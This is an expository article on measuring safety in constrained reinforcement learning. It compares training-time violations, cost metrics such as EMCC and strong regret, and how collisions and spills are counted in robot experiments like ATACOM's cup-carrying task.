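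A table of final results would mark all four policies as safe, because they all finished within the limit. But during training, P3O went so far over the limit that its average excess across the whole run was larger than the limit itself. This didn't give it a better policy, since both Lagrangian algorithms ended with about 50% more reward. FOCOPS never went over the limit, but its humanoid barely learned to move, so it was unlikely to go too fast. (Of the algorithms outside this comparison, PPO, PPOSauté and CRPO ended above the limit, with costs of 1,153, 480.5 and 29.) Whether violations during training matter once the policy is safe depends on where the training took place.

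P3O's design suggests one way fast learning could cause violations, though a comparison of four algorithms cannot establish that it does. The algorithm starts with a weight of 0.01 on cost and raises it by 10% at a time, so it needs 49 increases to reach a weight of 1. Early in training, the agent learns almost as if cost did not exist. PPOLag starts with no penalty, but its penalty grows in proportion to the excess cost, so it rises quickly after a large violation.

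Some of the tuning results fit this explanation. When Tomilin and colleagues started P3O with weights of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, its final rewards for pushing the block were 57.1, 47.9 and 34.0 respectively, so a later penalty went with a higher reward. The robot arm's results showed no such pattern.

Final results also hide a difference between PPOLag and PPOPID. The two end up close together, but PPOPID violated the limit less than PPOLag on every task where either of them violated it. PPOPID's mean efficiency was only slightly lower, so most of PPOLag's extra violations apparently weren't needed for faster learning.

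### A curve that only looks finished

The flat part of a learning curve can hide collisions even when the reward includes a heavy penalty for them. In *Deep RL for Autonomous Robots*, Andersson and Doherty (2019) gave PPO a deliberately easy problem. A robot moves on a plane at up to 2 metres per second and tries to stay near the centre of a small square, while up to three round obstacles cross the square at no more than 1 metre per second. The robot has no inertia and can always outrun the obstacles. At each step it loses one point for every metre it is from the centre, and up to 500 points for overlapping with an obstacle, depending on how deep the overlap is.

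The learning curve looks converged by 5 million steps. But when Andersson and Doherty extended training to 40 million steps and plotted the same kind of curve on a logarithmic scale, some runs were still improving very slowly and others seemed stuck. The robot still had about 0.1 to 0.2 hard collisions (those with an overlap of more than 20%) per minute, which would be 48 to 96 over an eight-hour shift. Training for up to 120 million steps with more cautious settings reduced the rate only slightly.

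The ordinary curve looks flat because hard collisions are too rare to change the average return much. An episode lasts 12.8 seconds, so even at the higher rate there is one hard collision in about 23 episodes. An overlap of 20% subtracts 100 points from the return per step. If it lasts a single step, it lowers the average return by about 4 points, on a chart whose vertical axis runs from −5,000 to 0. A collision that lasts five steps would lower the average by about 20 points, which is still hard to see.

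Andersson and Doherty suspected the algorithm rather than the task, because neural networks trained by imitation had already learned safe policies for harder versions of the task. In simpler tests they found two likely causes. PPO converged much more slowly when the environment was random and the agent explored little, and it often settled on a poor route when a better one required going around an obstacle.

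### Reward for speeding

In some tasks, the behaviour that earns reward also causes the cost. In *CAPSULE*, Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained three simulated robots (Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah) that earn more reward the faster they run and incur a cost when they exceed a speed limit. An agent that ignores the limit will probably earn more reward than one that obeys it.

CAPSULE, their own method, checks every action before the robot carries it out. It first learns a model of how the robot moves from a million recorded steps. It then needs a function *h* that is positive when the robot is safe, such as the speed limit minus the current speed, and enforces a rule of this form:

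> *h*(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × *h*(current state), with α between 0 and 1

If α is 0.5 and the robot is 1 metre per second under the limit, the next action must leave it at least 0.5 metres per second under, the one after that at least 0.25, and so on, so the robot can approach the limit but not cross it. When the learning agent proposes an action that would break this rule, CAPSULE searches for the smallest correction that satisfies it. CAPSULE also leaves a margin for errors in the model. If no action would satisfy the rule, it allows a small breach at a high penalty.

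On Hopper, CAPSULE had the fewest violations and TRPO-Lagrangian the most. TRPO-Lagrangian earned more reward, which Narava and colleagues attribute directly to its disregard for the speed limit. They found the same pattern on Walker. On HalfCheetah, the episode continues even if the robot topples over or speeds, so agents could keep collecting both reward and violations, and violations rose for every algorithm.

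The explanation is convincing because speed brings both the reward and the violations, but the experiment has limits. Training lasted only a million steps, with five seeds. The violation counts come from ten test episodes after each update, so they exclude any violations during exploration. CAPSULE also started with a million steps of recorded data, as many as it then used for training, and on a real robot any violations while collecting that data would have to be counted too.

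### When fewer accidents mean faster learning

So far, safer algorithms have mostly earned less reward or learned more slowly. In *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) found the reverse with a simulated car on a 400-metre stretch of two-lane road. The car shares the road with two others, one of which may pull out to overtake.

Chen and colleagues trained the car twice with the same learning algorithm, once with a safety supervisor and once without. The supervisor predicts whether the other drivers will change lanes and projects all the cars' paths 0.7 seconds ahead. If it predicts a collision, it makes the car stay in its lane instead of changing lanes, or slow down instead of accelerating. It also stores the rejected action in the agent's memory with the penalty for a crash, so the agent can learn from crashes that were only predicted.

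The car collided in 129 of 1,500 training episodes (8.6%) without the supervisor and in none with it. The supervised car collected much more reward in the first 200 episodes, but the two learning curves reached about the same level around episode 800. After that, the unsupervised car's reward still fluctuated because it kept crashing.

Safety and fast learning went together here because a crash ends the episode. When the unsupervised car crashed, it lost the experience it could have gained from the rest of the drive. It also lost 2,000 points, while driving at the ideal speed earned 10 points per step. Preventing crashes therefore removed an obstacle to learning. In Safety Gym, a robot can shorten its route by driving through a hazard circle, and the episode continues. The reward given to PPO and TRPO contains no penalty for this, so an algorithm that keeps the robot out of hazard circles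 makes it give up a useful shortcut.

CRAX offers some support for this distinction. On the second level of the goal-collecting task, where solid obstacles block the robot's way, FOCOPS earned a reward of 73.3 with a safety cost of 24.6, while PPO earned only 30.0 with a cost of 97.3. But PPOLag was safer than FOCOPS and earned only 16.7, so not every cautious algorithm learns well around solid obstacles.

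Chen and colleagues also gave the supervisor an unusual advantage, because it predicts when the simulated drivers will change lanes using the same model that makes those drivers' decisions. They had fitted that model to a single person, and it matched about five in six of that person's decisions. In real traffic, the supervisor would therefore make mistakes that it could not make in the simulation. The collision figure without supervision is also uncertain, since an earlier passage in the paper gives a different figure of about 14.5%.

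Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, tested a case where accidents do not interrupt the task. A simulated robot arm must reach a target behind two pillars it cannot observe. The pillars drift by up to 15 millimetres, but their usual positions stay the same, so the arm can learn roughly where they are. The arm can pass straight through them at a penalty of 0.2 points per step, so the plain success rate stays close to 100% even for a policy that collides in 80% of episodes.

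Hao compared this reward with one that also penalises the arm for coming within 8 centimetres of a pillar, more heavily the closer it gets. The ordinary collision penalty is the same whether the arm passes 1 millimetre or 10 centimetres from a pillar, so it provides no signal before contact. Each version had 30 seeds and 150,000 training steps.

| | With proximity penalty | Without |
|---|---|---|
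| Seeds that reached zero collisions and stayed there | 30 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| Median steps to get there | 15,000 | 120,000 (successful seeds only) |
| Collision rate at the end of training | 0% | 4.0% |
| Target reached at the end of training | 93.5% | 99.0% |

Hao first tested the policies at 15,000 steps, so many of them may have stopped colliding sooner. If the nine unsuccessful seeds count as taking the full 150,000 steps, the median without the proximity penalty rises to 127,500, at least eight times as long as with it.

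But the speed-up applies only to eliminating collisions. The safe success rate did not differ significantly in seven of the ten tests during training. The arm with the proximity penalty took paths about 19% longer and more often failed to reach targets at the far edge of the area. This is closer to the trade-off in Safety Gym than to Chen and colleagues' result, as expected when a collision has little consequence and the path through the pillar is shorter.

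The wider path made a large difference only when Hao made the pillars thicker than in training. At the original radius of 30 millimetres, the safe success rate was almost the same with the proximity penalty (94.3%) as without it (92.5%). At 55 millimetres, the rates were 89.4% and 9.5%. The policy trained with the penalty had learned to keep about 48 millimetres away from the pillars and the other only about 10, but the safe success rate at the original radius did not show this difference. Raising the collision penalty to 50 times its original value did not reliably help. Only two of ten seeds trained that way still had a safe success rate of at least 50% with the thickest pillars.

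In both studies the safer learner also had better information. Chen and colleagues' supervisor used knowledge of how the other drivers make decisions, and Hao's proximity penalty used the exact position and size of the pillars during training. The algorithms in Safety Gym and CRAX had to behave unsafely first to learn which behaviour was unsafe. Tomilin and colleagues say this is why all four algorithms noticeably exceeded the limit while learning to push the block and drive in circles.

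## Does harm done during training count if the final policy is safe?

The violations in CRAX hurt nobody because they were simulated. A team that trains a robot entirely in simulation can let it crash a million times without harming anyone, so only the finished policy's safety record matters. If the same robot learns in a hospital corridor, it can injure people during training, and those injuries count even if the final policy is safe.

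Ray and colleagues accept both points. They write that dangerous exploration is usually not a concern when all training takes place in a simulator, and they credit simulators with most of reinforcement learning's successes up to 2019. But they expect training to move into the real world, because useful simulators of people and very complex systems would be hard to build. For example, a recommender system should not expose users to psychologically harmful content. If it learns from its users' reactions, its mistakes during training also reach those users.

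Research on training-time safety still relies heavily on simulators. The finer measures described below come from four papers published between 2024 and 2026, all of which tested them on simulated robots or in simulated mazes. One of these, *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), leaves real robots to future work. The violations in these papers give a rough idea of how much harm an algorithm would do if it learned on hardware. They probably overestimate that harm, since few people would put a completely untrained policy on an expensive robot.

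A more cautious team might train in a simulator first and finish on hardware, which makes harm harder to count. Suppose a robot takes 10 million simulated steps at a cost rate of 0.05 and then 100,000 real steps at 0.01. It takes 500,000 unsafe steps in simulation and 1,000 on hardware. The cost rate over the whole run is 0.0496, and doubling the unsafe steps on hardware would raise it only to 0.0497. A useful report would give separate figures for the two phases.

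A robot that keeps learning after release has no final policy. Any harm it does during training is also harm done in deployment, and a good record last month doesn't guarantee one next month. In Xie and Liu's intersection experiment, for example, D-DDPG learned a good policy but lost it by the end of training.

### Cost rate or total cost?

When the harm is real, the length of training matters as well as the cost rate. Suppose algorithm A converges after 1 million steps with a cost rate of 0.02, and algorithm B after 4 million steps with a cost rate of 0.01. B has the lower rate, but its total cost is 40,000, against 20,000 for A, because it trains for four times as long (about 111 hours instead of 28, at ten steps per second).

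Faster convergence can therefore make training safer. This advantage disappears if A's cost rate reaches four times B's, and fast learners can also do more harm than slow ones, as P3O did in CRAX.

Harm done in use can reverse the ranking again. Suppose A's finished policy has a cost rate of 0.004 and B's has 0.002. B took 20,000 more unsafe steps in training but averages 0.002 fewer per step in use, so their totals are equal after 10 million steps in use. A single robot running continuously gets there in less than twelve days, and 100 robots running copies of the policy get there in less than three hours. So even when training happens on hardware, the deployed policy can easily account for most of the harm. If both algorithms had trained in a simulator, B would be the safer choice from the first real step.

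Ray and colleagues knew that their preference for the rate was open to dispute. They prefer it mainly because a lower rate means fewer unsafe things happened. They also find it more informative than a total when runs differ in length, and easy to check against the limit. With episodes of 1,000 steps, A's rate of 0.02 is 20 unsafe steps per episode, which is under the benchmark's limit of 25.

The main reason holds only for runs of equal length. In Safety Gym, every algorithm trains a given robot for the same number of steps, so the rate and the total produce the same ranking. Ray and colleagues also apply their rule for comparing safe agents only to agents with equal amounts of training. The two rankings can differ when each team stops as soon as its own algorithm has converged, as a team paying for robot time would.

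### A training run that passes on average

The rate also hides large swings in cost, as in the invented run below. Each episode has 1,000 steps, the limit is 25, and the policy changes after every episode.

| Episode | Cost | Compared with the limit | Longest unbroken run of unsafe steps | Job done? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | +45 | 60 | No |
| 2 | 50 | +25 | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | 10 | −15 | 5 | Yes |
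| 4 | 5 | −20 | 5 | Yes |
| 5 | 40 | +15 | 40 | Yes |
| 6 | 35 | +10 | 5 | Yes |
| 7 | 5 | −20 | 5 | Yes |
| 8 | 0 | −25 | 0 | No |
| 9 | 30 | +5 | 5 | Yes |
| 10 | 5 | −20 | 5 | Yes |

The total cost is 250 over 10,000 steps, a rate of 0.025. On average, this run exactly meets the limit, although half of its episodes exceeded it.

Episodes 5 and 6 have similar costs, but in episode 5 all 40 unsafe steps came in one stretch, as if the robot had parked in a danger zone. In episode 6, it never stayed longer than five steps. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed a measure that separates the two cases. They call it expected maximum consecutive cost steps, or EMCC. A batch here is the set of episodes that the agent collects before its policy changes:

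> score of a batch = the highest value, among its episodes, of (longest run of unsafe steps ÷ episode length)
>
> EMCC = average score of all batches

In the invented training run, each batch has one episode. The longest streaks add up to 150 steps, or 15 per episode, so the EMCC is 15 ÷ 1,000 = 0.015. Eckel and colleagues also calculate it separately for each third of training, because most exploration happens early and a later period with few violations would lower the overall figure. The first three episodes here have an EMCC of 0.028. Another variant averages only the worst batches, which gives 0.05 for the worst fifth (episodes 1 and 5).

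Eckel and colleagues argue that a long violation does more harm than several short ones and teaches the agent less. An agent learns where the edge of a forbidden area is by briefly crossing it, but learns little about the edge by wandering inside. They built a simple test around this idea, Circle2D, in which the reward rises towards the centre of a forbidden circle. The best permitted spot lies in a corridor on the far side of the circle from the start. In the easiest version that lets the agent enter the forbidden area, only one of five algorithms ended up in that corridor while keeping to the limit.

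The argument about harm is convincing for a motor that overheats or a car that speeds, but less so for collisions. A robot that leans against one wall for forty steps has a much worse EMCC than a robot that bumps into seven people for five steps each, yet most people would rather have the first robot.

Zhang and colleagues separate how often the limit is broken from how badly:

> violation rate = episodes over the limit ÷ all episodes
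>
> violation magnitude = total excess over the limit ÷ episodes over the limit

Five of the ten episodes went over the limit, by 45, 25, 15, 10 and 5, so the violation rate is 50% and the magnitude is 100 ÷ 5 = 20. Magnitude alone can be misleading. If the robot had avoided the two smallest violations, in episodes 6 and 9, the magnitude would have risen to 85 ÷ 3 ≈ 28, because only the three largest would be left to average. Multiplying the rate by the magnitude avoids this problem, because it gives the average excess per episode, which would have fallen from 10 to 8.5.

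In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) were more interested in how quickly an algorithm recovers. They average the cost over stretches of training called epochs. In the invented run, an epoch is one episode.

> violation frequency = epochs over the limit ÷ all epochs, leaving out the first 30% of training
>
> time to safety = number of epochs from the start of a violation until the cost is back within the limit

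If we leave out the first three episodes, three of the remaining seven broke the limit, a violation frequency of 43%. Across all ten episodes, violations began in episodes 1, 5 and 9, and the agent returned to safety in episodes 3, 7 and 10. The times to safety are therefore 2, 2 and 1 episodes, an average of 1.7.

The violation frequency leaves out episodes 1 and 2, which had the two highest costs of the run. This is sensible for a simulated robot, since an untrained policy is expected to be unsafe and the main question is whether the algorithm learns to avoid violations. On hardware, most of the damage may happen in the first 30% of training, so Eckel and colleagues' separate figure for the first third would be more useful.

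Belouadah and colleagues also measure how much reward the agent keeps while it recovers, because a fast recovery can mean giving up a lot of it. Their algorithm, CSPO, adds a correction whenever the cost is over the limit. The more sharply the cost responds to small changes in the policy, the smaller the correction, since a large one would overshoot.

Recovery took longer where the cost responded sharply on all three tasks for which the paper compares the two situations: 6.2 epochs against 2.3 for a humanoid, 5.3 against 3.6 for a four-legged robot called Ant, and 7.5 against 4.2 for HalfCheetah. The paper presents this as a deliberate trade, in which the agent recovers more slowly but keeps its reward. That is a good trade in a simulator, but on hardware someone would have to decide how many extra epochs over the limit the reward is worth.

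Fast recovery doesn't guarantee the best final policy either. Belouadah and colleagues report that CSPO had few violations and short recoveries across all nine of their tasks. But on HalfCheetah, where both CSPO and FOCOPS finished within the limit, CSPO's final return was about 2,008 and FOCOPS's was 2,871.

None of these measures records whether the robot did its job. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, combine the job and the limit in one count:

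> safe goal count = number of training episodes in which the agent reaches its goal and every cost stays within its limit

The invented robot finished its job in eight episodes and kept to the limit in four of those (3, 4, 7 and 10), so its safe goal count is 4. The safe success rate uses a stricter meaning of "safe", which allows no safety events. The run's safe success rate is zero, because the only episode without an unsafe step was episode 8, in which the robot didn't finish the job.

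Girstl and colleagues like the count because one disastrous episode can't distort it. For a safety measure, this is also a drawback, since episodes with costs of 26 and 900 affect it equally. The count also never falls, so an algorithm that learns to be safe and then forgets keeps all its earlier successes. Girstl and colleagues therefore also report the safe goal rate, which is how often recent episodes were safe successes.

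The count was tested in simulated mazes of one, two or three rooms, with a limit of five steps in forbidden cells per episode. Training lasted 500,000 steps, and an episode ended when the agent reached the goal, so an agent that learned quickly and took short routes had more chances to score. The count therefore includes convergence speed without requiring a decision about when the algorithm converged.

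In mazes of one and two rooms without forbidden cells, many established algorithms reached the goal more often than SafeDSR, Girstl and colleagues' own method. When forbidden cells were added, SafeDSR had the highest safe goal count in the mazes of two and three rooms. But Girstl and colleagues had tuned SafeDSR for this work and ran most of its competitors on default settings, so its lead may be partly a result of tuning.

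The table below compares the invented run with a steady one. In every episode of the steady run, the robot does its job and has 25 unsafe steps, in five bursts of five.

| Measure | Swinging run | Steady run |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 250 | 250 |
| Cost rate | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| EMCC | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| Violation rate | 50% | 0% |
| Violation magnitude | 20 | No violations |
| Violation frequency | 43% | 0% |
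| Average time to safety | 1.7 epochs | No violations |
| Safe goal count | 4 | 10 |

The steady run is equal or better on every line, and Ray and colleagues agree that a steady run is clearly preferable to a swinging one with the same rate. But both robots took 250 unsafe steps. If each of those steps was a bump against someone's leg, the steady robot bumped people just as often, and it is better mainly because its behaviour is easier to predict. Someone who looked only at the last episode would choose the swinging robot, whose final cost was 5.

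### Violations that cancel

The differences from the limit, in the third column of the first table, add up to zero. Someone who measured safety by this sum would conclude that the robot had on balance committed no violations, although it committed five in ten episodes.

This problem comes up in the theory of constrained Markov decision processes, the mathematical model behind constrained reinforcement learning. Theorists judge a learning algorithm by its regret, which compares everything the agent did over *K* episodes with what the best permitted policy would have done. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two kinds of regret for a constraint. With *C*ₖ for the average cost of the policy in episode *k* and *d* for the limit, they are:

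> signed regret = (*C*₁ − *d*) + (*C*₂ − *d*) + … + (*C*ₖ − *d*)
>
> strong regret = max(0, *C*₁ − *d*) + max(0, *C*₂ − *d*) + … + max(0, *C*ₖ − *d*)

In signed regret, a very safe episode offsets an unsafe one. Strong regret replaces every negative difference with zero, so nothing can offset a violation. If each cost in the invented run is also its policy's average, the signed regret is 0 and the strong regret is 45 + 25 + 15 + 10 + 5 = 100. Tomilin and colleagues' cumulative violation follows the same principle as strong regret.

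Rewards can cancel in the same way. A policy that breaks the limit may earn more than the best permitted policy, and this surplus can offset an episode in which the agent was too cautious. An agent that alternates between breaking the limit and being too cautious can therefore look both safe and nearly optimal in the signed sums, without ever having had a policy that was either. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that this also matters for the finished policy. If the policies are good only on average, the team can't simply deploy the last one. So swings during training can be a problem even in a simulator, although a team there can at least test many checkpoints easily and pick a safe one.

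Adaptive penalties tend to cause such swings, as Dai and colleagues found. A typical rule, here with a step size of 0.01, is:

> new penalty = old penalty + 0.01 × (cost − limit), but never less than 0

With the costs from the invented run and a starting value of 0, the penalty rises to 0.45 after episode 1 and 0.70 after episode 2. Two episodes under the limit bring it down to 0.35, and then the cost goes over the limit again. After episode 10, the penalty is back at exactly 0, as if the robot had never broken the limit. Zhang and colleagues explain that this kind of penalty is a running total of past violations, so it reacts slowly and overshoots. The total is signed, so the algorithm itself lets episodes under the limit cancel out violations.

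Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms. For the two that solve a full constrained planning problem before every episode, they proved that strong regret grows no faster than roughly the square root of *K*. For the other two, which use adaptive penalties and need less computation, they could prove this bound only for signed regret. They left open whether penalty methods could do better.

Müller and colleagues partly settled that question with OptAug-CMDP, a penalty method with the stronger guarantee. It begins by running a policy already known to be safe with room to spare. For a race car, this could be a policy that stays well inside the track, however slowly it drives. The algorithm uses these episodes to build a model of the environment, then explores with a penalty that includes the square of any excess over the safety limit, which keeps the policy from swinging around that limit.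 The proof covers only problems with a finite number of states and actions, so it doesn't apply to the simulated robots in CRAX.

Suppose an algorithm's strong regret after *K* episodes is at most 10 × √*K*. After 10,000 episodes, the total excess is at most 1,000, so at most 200 episodes (2%) can have gone over the limit by 5 or more. After a million episodes, that number is at most 2,000 (0.2%). Violations become rarer, but the guarantee allows their total to keep growing. A bound on signed regret is a weaker guarantee, because a policy whose cost alternates between 50 and 0 never has a signed regret above 25 but breaks the limit in every other episode.

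Strong regret still allows some cancellation because it compares the limit with a policy's *average* cost, so high-cost and low-cost episodes under the same policy offset each other. The earlier policy, with a cost of 250 in one episode out of ten and 0 in the rest, has a strong regret of zero.

Strong regret also excludes all costs below the limit. Ray and colleagues prefer to count all costs, arguing that equal sums of cost usually mean equal risk. The invented run could be scored as 250 unsafe steps in total, an excess of 100, or a signed sum of 0. The total seems right for collisions, because a person the robot hit within its allowance is no better off than one it hit beyond it. The excess makes more sense for something like heat or vibration, which does little damage below a certain level. The signed sum can suit a cost such as electricity, if the owner has a fixed monthly budget, but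 it is a poor measure of injuries because a careful episode doesn't heal people hurt in an earlier one.

The designer of a robot that operates among people may want no violations at any point in training. Efroni and colleagues describe a family of methods, called conservative exploration, that aim for something close to this. The agent starts with a baseline policy whose performance is known and runs it until it has earned enough reward to risk trying new actions. With high probability, its performance never falls behind the baseline by more than a small margin. A 2020 extension to safety constraints also needs a safe starting policy and advance knowledge of how the environment responds to each action. Efroni and colleagues judge that conservative exploration performs poorly in practice because it is too cautious.

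## How are collisions and spills counted on robots?

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) counted how often a robot carrying a cup of water bumped into a person or spilled the water. The robot, a TIAGo++ with a wheeled base and arms, had to carry the cup upright to a target point while a person worked at the same table. It learned the task in simulation, next to a virtual person who replayed the recorded movements of a real one. The real person had moved around near the table without paying attention to a robot. Each episode began at a random point in the recording, so the robot couldn't memorise what the person would do.

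### Commands that shrink near a person

Most algorithms in earlier sections learn to avoid unsafe behaviour from a penalty or a cost. Liu and colleagues' method, ATACOM, instead changes what the robot's commands do. It requires certain points on the robot to keep a set distance from the person, the table and the ground. A neural network estimates those distances for whatever posture the person is in.

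Suppose the required distance is 10 cm and the robot's hand is 50 cm from the person. The hand has 40 cm to spare, which engineers call slack. ATACOM treats the slack as an extra coordinate, next to the robot's position, and ties the two together with an equation. In its simplest form, the equation is:

> (required distance − actual distance) + slack = 0, with slack never below 0

ATACOM uses a version of this equation whose solutions, which are combinations of position and slack, form a curved surface. The robot may only move along that surface. When the hand is far from the person, the agent's commands go through almost unchanged. As the hand gets closer, the same command moves it less towards the person. At 10 cm, the command no longer moves the hand closer, but commands to move sideways still work. If the person approaches, ATACOM adds a movement to compensate. The learning algorithm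 can try any command, because ATACOM converts each one into a movement that should be safe.

The method can still fail, because a controller works in short steps and a straight step can leave a curved surface. ATACOM therefore includes a correction that pulls the robot back. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, a 2024 successor, analyzes the method theoretically and tests it on a real robot that plays air hockey. It concludes that disturbances lead to bounded violations, which is a weaker guarantee than no violations. If the constraint requires the robot to keep a distance larger than that bound, the robot can break the constraint without touching anyone. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the correction and still aims to avoid violations throughout learning.

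### Nine collisions and four spills

Liu and colleagues' robot had 9.2 ± 8.11 collisions over 2 million training steps. They then ran the finished policy for 10,000 steps, and 4 ± 3.16 episodes included a spill. Finally, they ran 25 trials on the real robot, with granulated sugar in the cup instead of water. There were no collisions, and 24 trials succeeded.

The simulated collision count covers a period 200 times as long as the spill count, so the table converts both to common units. The conversion uses assumed values of 500 steps per episode and 30 steps per second, taken from the paper's manipulation tasks, because Liu and colleagues don't give either figure for the cup task.

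| | Collisions during training | Episodes with a spill, finished policy |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 9.2 in 2,000,000 steps | 4 in 10,000 steps |
| Per 10,000 steps | 0.046 | 4 |
| Per 100 episodes | 0.23 | 20 |
| Per hour of operation | 0.5 | 43 |

On these assumptions, the robot hit something once every two hours while learning, and the finished policy spilled in one of every five deliveries. But the number of test episodes is unknown. If episodes lasted only 100 steps, there were 100 of them and the spill rate was 4%, the same as on the real robot.

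The paper also doesn't explain the ± figures for this task. They are probably standard deviations across training runs. If so, the runs differed a great deal, and some may have had hardly any collisions while others had about twice the average.

The two counts also cover different periods. Liu and colleagues don't report spills during training or collisions by the finished policy in simulation. To save computing time and energy, they didn't run competing algorithms on the cup task, so it's unclear whether 9.2 collisions is few for a robot learning this task. They did compare algorithms on a simpler task, in which the robot drives around a room where another robot is moving. ATACOM had far fewer collisions than the other learned methods on that task and came closer to its goals.

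In the real trials, an episode counts as a success if it ends without a spill, even if the cup never reaches its target. A robot that held its cup still would therefore succeed. The 96% success rate means that 4% of episodes ended with a spill. In simulation, the cup ended up 14 cm from its target on average. None of the 25 real trials had a collision, but the true collision rate could still be several per cent.

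### When is a spill a safety failure?

Liu and colleagues write that their robot "trades off a small percentage of task failure to ensure 100% safety". Here, the one trial with spilled sugar counts as a task failure, and safety means only that the robot hit nobody and nothing. Their training method also treats avoiding collisions as a constraint, which the robot may not trade for anything, while keeping the cup upright is one term in the reward. A policy can therefore accept a little more tilt if it gains enough reward elsewhere.

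This is a reasonable choice for sugar or cold water, since someone can wipe the table and refill the cup. If the cup holds hot coffee, the same tilt can burn a person the robot never touched. Spilled acid can injure people even if it lands on the floor. A policy's spill rate doesn't include what was in the cup or where it landed, which determine whether a spill is a safety event.

Suppose a robot makes 100 deliveries, spills in three and bumps into someone in another. If it carries cold water, the spills count as failed deliveries and only the collision counts as a safety event. If it carries hot coffee, all four count as safety events, even though the robot moved in exactly the same way. Reporting spills and collisions separately lets readers decide whether to count the spills as safety events, which they can't do from a single figure for "safe deliveries".

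*Clutter-Aware Spill-Free Liquid Transport via Learned Dynamics* (Abderezaei, Pasricha and colleagues, 2024) counts a run as successful only if the robot neither spills nor hits anything. One motivation is work in chemistry laboratories, where a robot has to move open vessels inside a fume hood and a spill could easily be worse than a knock against the glass.

The system is a planner and doesn't use reinforcement learning. It uses the container's shape and liquid level to calculate how far the container can tilt before it overflows. A wine glass can tilt by 39° when it is 80% full and by 65° when it is 30% full. The planner looks for a path around the obstacles that stays within this angle. A neural network, trained on 700 recorded movements of people and a robot carrying containers, then predicts whether the liquid will spill at the planned speed. If it predicts a spill, the planner halves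 the permitted jerk (how abruptly the acceleration may change) and checks again.

The robot succeeded in 29 of 30 runs and failed once, when it spilled from a glass that was 70% full and could tilt by only 35°. This result looks almost the same as Liu and colleagues' 24 out of 25. Their real robot had no collisions, so its success rate would still be 96% under the stricter definition. The two definitions could give very different rates for a robot that collides more often.

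In the chemistry setting, the planner's network judged 11 of 12 movements correctly for both a beaker and a graduated cylinder that it had not seen in training, but only 8 of 12 for an unseen round-bottom flask. Accuracy gives the same weight to both kinds of error, although wrongly predicting a spill only makes the robot slower than necessary, while missing one lets the robot spill the chemical.

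Researchers also have to decide what counts as a spill. In *RL-100* (2025), a robot hand learns to pour nuts and snacks from a cup onto a plate. A pour fails if the robot misaligns the cup and food lands beside the plate, but pieces that bounce out don't count. This definition is sensible for snacks, but a laboratory or café pouring boiling liquid would need a stricter one, because splashes can burn someone even when the cup is well aimed.

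The spill rate also depends on the task. A robot that has to empty a large jug into a small glass will spill however well it pours. *Robot Pouring* (Maldonado, Krumme and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to identify the cause of a particular spill in simulation by estimating how likely the spill would have been if one factor, such as the width of the receiving container, had been different. This helps to distinguish a poor policy from an impossible task, which a spill rate alone cannot do.

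Avoiding a collision can also cause a spill. If someone steps in front of a robot carrying soup, braking hard may prevent the collision but throw the soup at the person. *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots* (Hynninen and Kyrki, 2026) describes an emergency stop for this case. It accounts for the liquid's movement as it repeatedly calculates the fastest way to stop without spilling, and it worked in simulation and on a real robot arm. A test that counts only collisions would score it no higher than an ordinary emergency stop, and might score it lower because the ordinary one stops sooner.

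*Spill-free liquid container handling using deep reinforcement learning agents in feedback control* (Shakya, Fogel and Pillai, 2026) makes avoiding spills the agents' main task, whereas Liu and colleagues' robot learns to keep the cup upright as one part of a delivery.

### Per step, per hour or per delivery?

Robotics papers divide their collision and spill counts by different quantities, and the choice can change which robot looks safer. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles*, Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues (2024) report the average time until a collision. They trained a simulated robot arm to reach one target after another, and in one test balls flew at it from random directions. A second policy, trained only to dodge, takes over whenever a neural network estimates that the risk of a collision is too high.

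The designer chooses how readily the dodging policy takes over. The table shows two settings for the test with the balls. The last column is the product of the two columns before it.

| Share of actions replaced at the start of training | Targets reached per second | Seconds until a collision | Targets reached per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.71 | 69 | 49 |
| 30% | 0.51 | 83 | 42 |

The more cautious robot goes longer between collisions, but it works so slowly that it has more collisions per target. The difference is modest and could be due to chance, but the same thing can happen with any robot that gains safety by slowing down.

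The right denominator for a collision rate depends on who is using it. Someone who shares a room with the robot all day should care about collisions per hour. A hospital that runs the robot each day until it has made 500 deliveries should care about collisions per delivery. Collisions per kilometre suit robots that travel routes of different lengths.

Collisions per step is a convenient measure for comparing learning algorithms on one task, but it works less well for comparing robots, because the duration of a step varies. One collision in 1,000 steps means one every 33 seconds for a robot that takes 30 steps per second, but one every 100 seconds for Kiemel and colleagues' robot, which takes ten.

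The total also doesn't show what the robot hit. In another of Kiemel and colleagues' tests, a simulated person reaches for random points near the arm. When the arm moved at random, it collided after 3.4 seconds on average. Of those collisions, 21% were with the person, 41% with the table and 38% with the arm itself. The arm therefore hit the person about once every 16 seconds.

When the arm could brake to avoid collisions, the average time between collisions rose to 31.9 seconds, more than nine times as long. But braking eliminated collisions with the table and with the arm itself, leaving only those with the person. The average time between collisions with the person only about doubled, from 16 seconds to 32. Reporting only the average for all collisions would make braking look far more helpful to the person than it was.

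### A bump or a long scrape

Dividing by the right quantity doesn't settle what counts as *one* collision. A robot that slides along a wall for three metres may add one collision to the count or dozens, depending on how the software detects contact. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *NeuronsGym*, describe this problem and point out that a longer route also brings more collisions, even if the robot is equally careful on every metre. They propose a measure called SFPL, short for safety weighted by path length:

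> SFPL = average over all trials of (distance travelled without contact ÷ total distance travelled)

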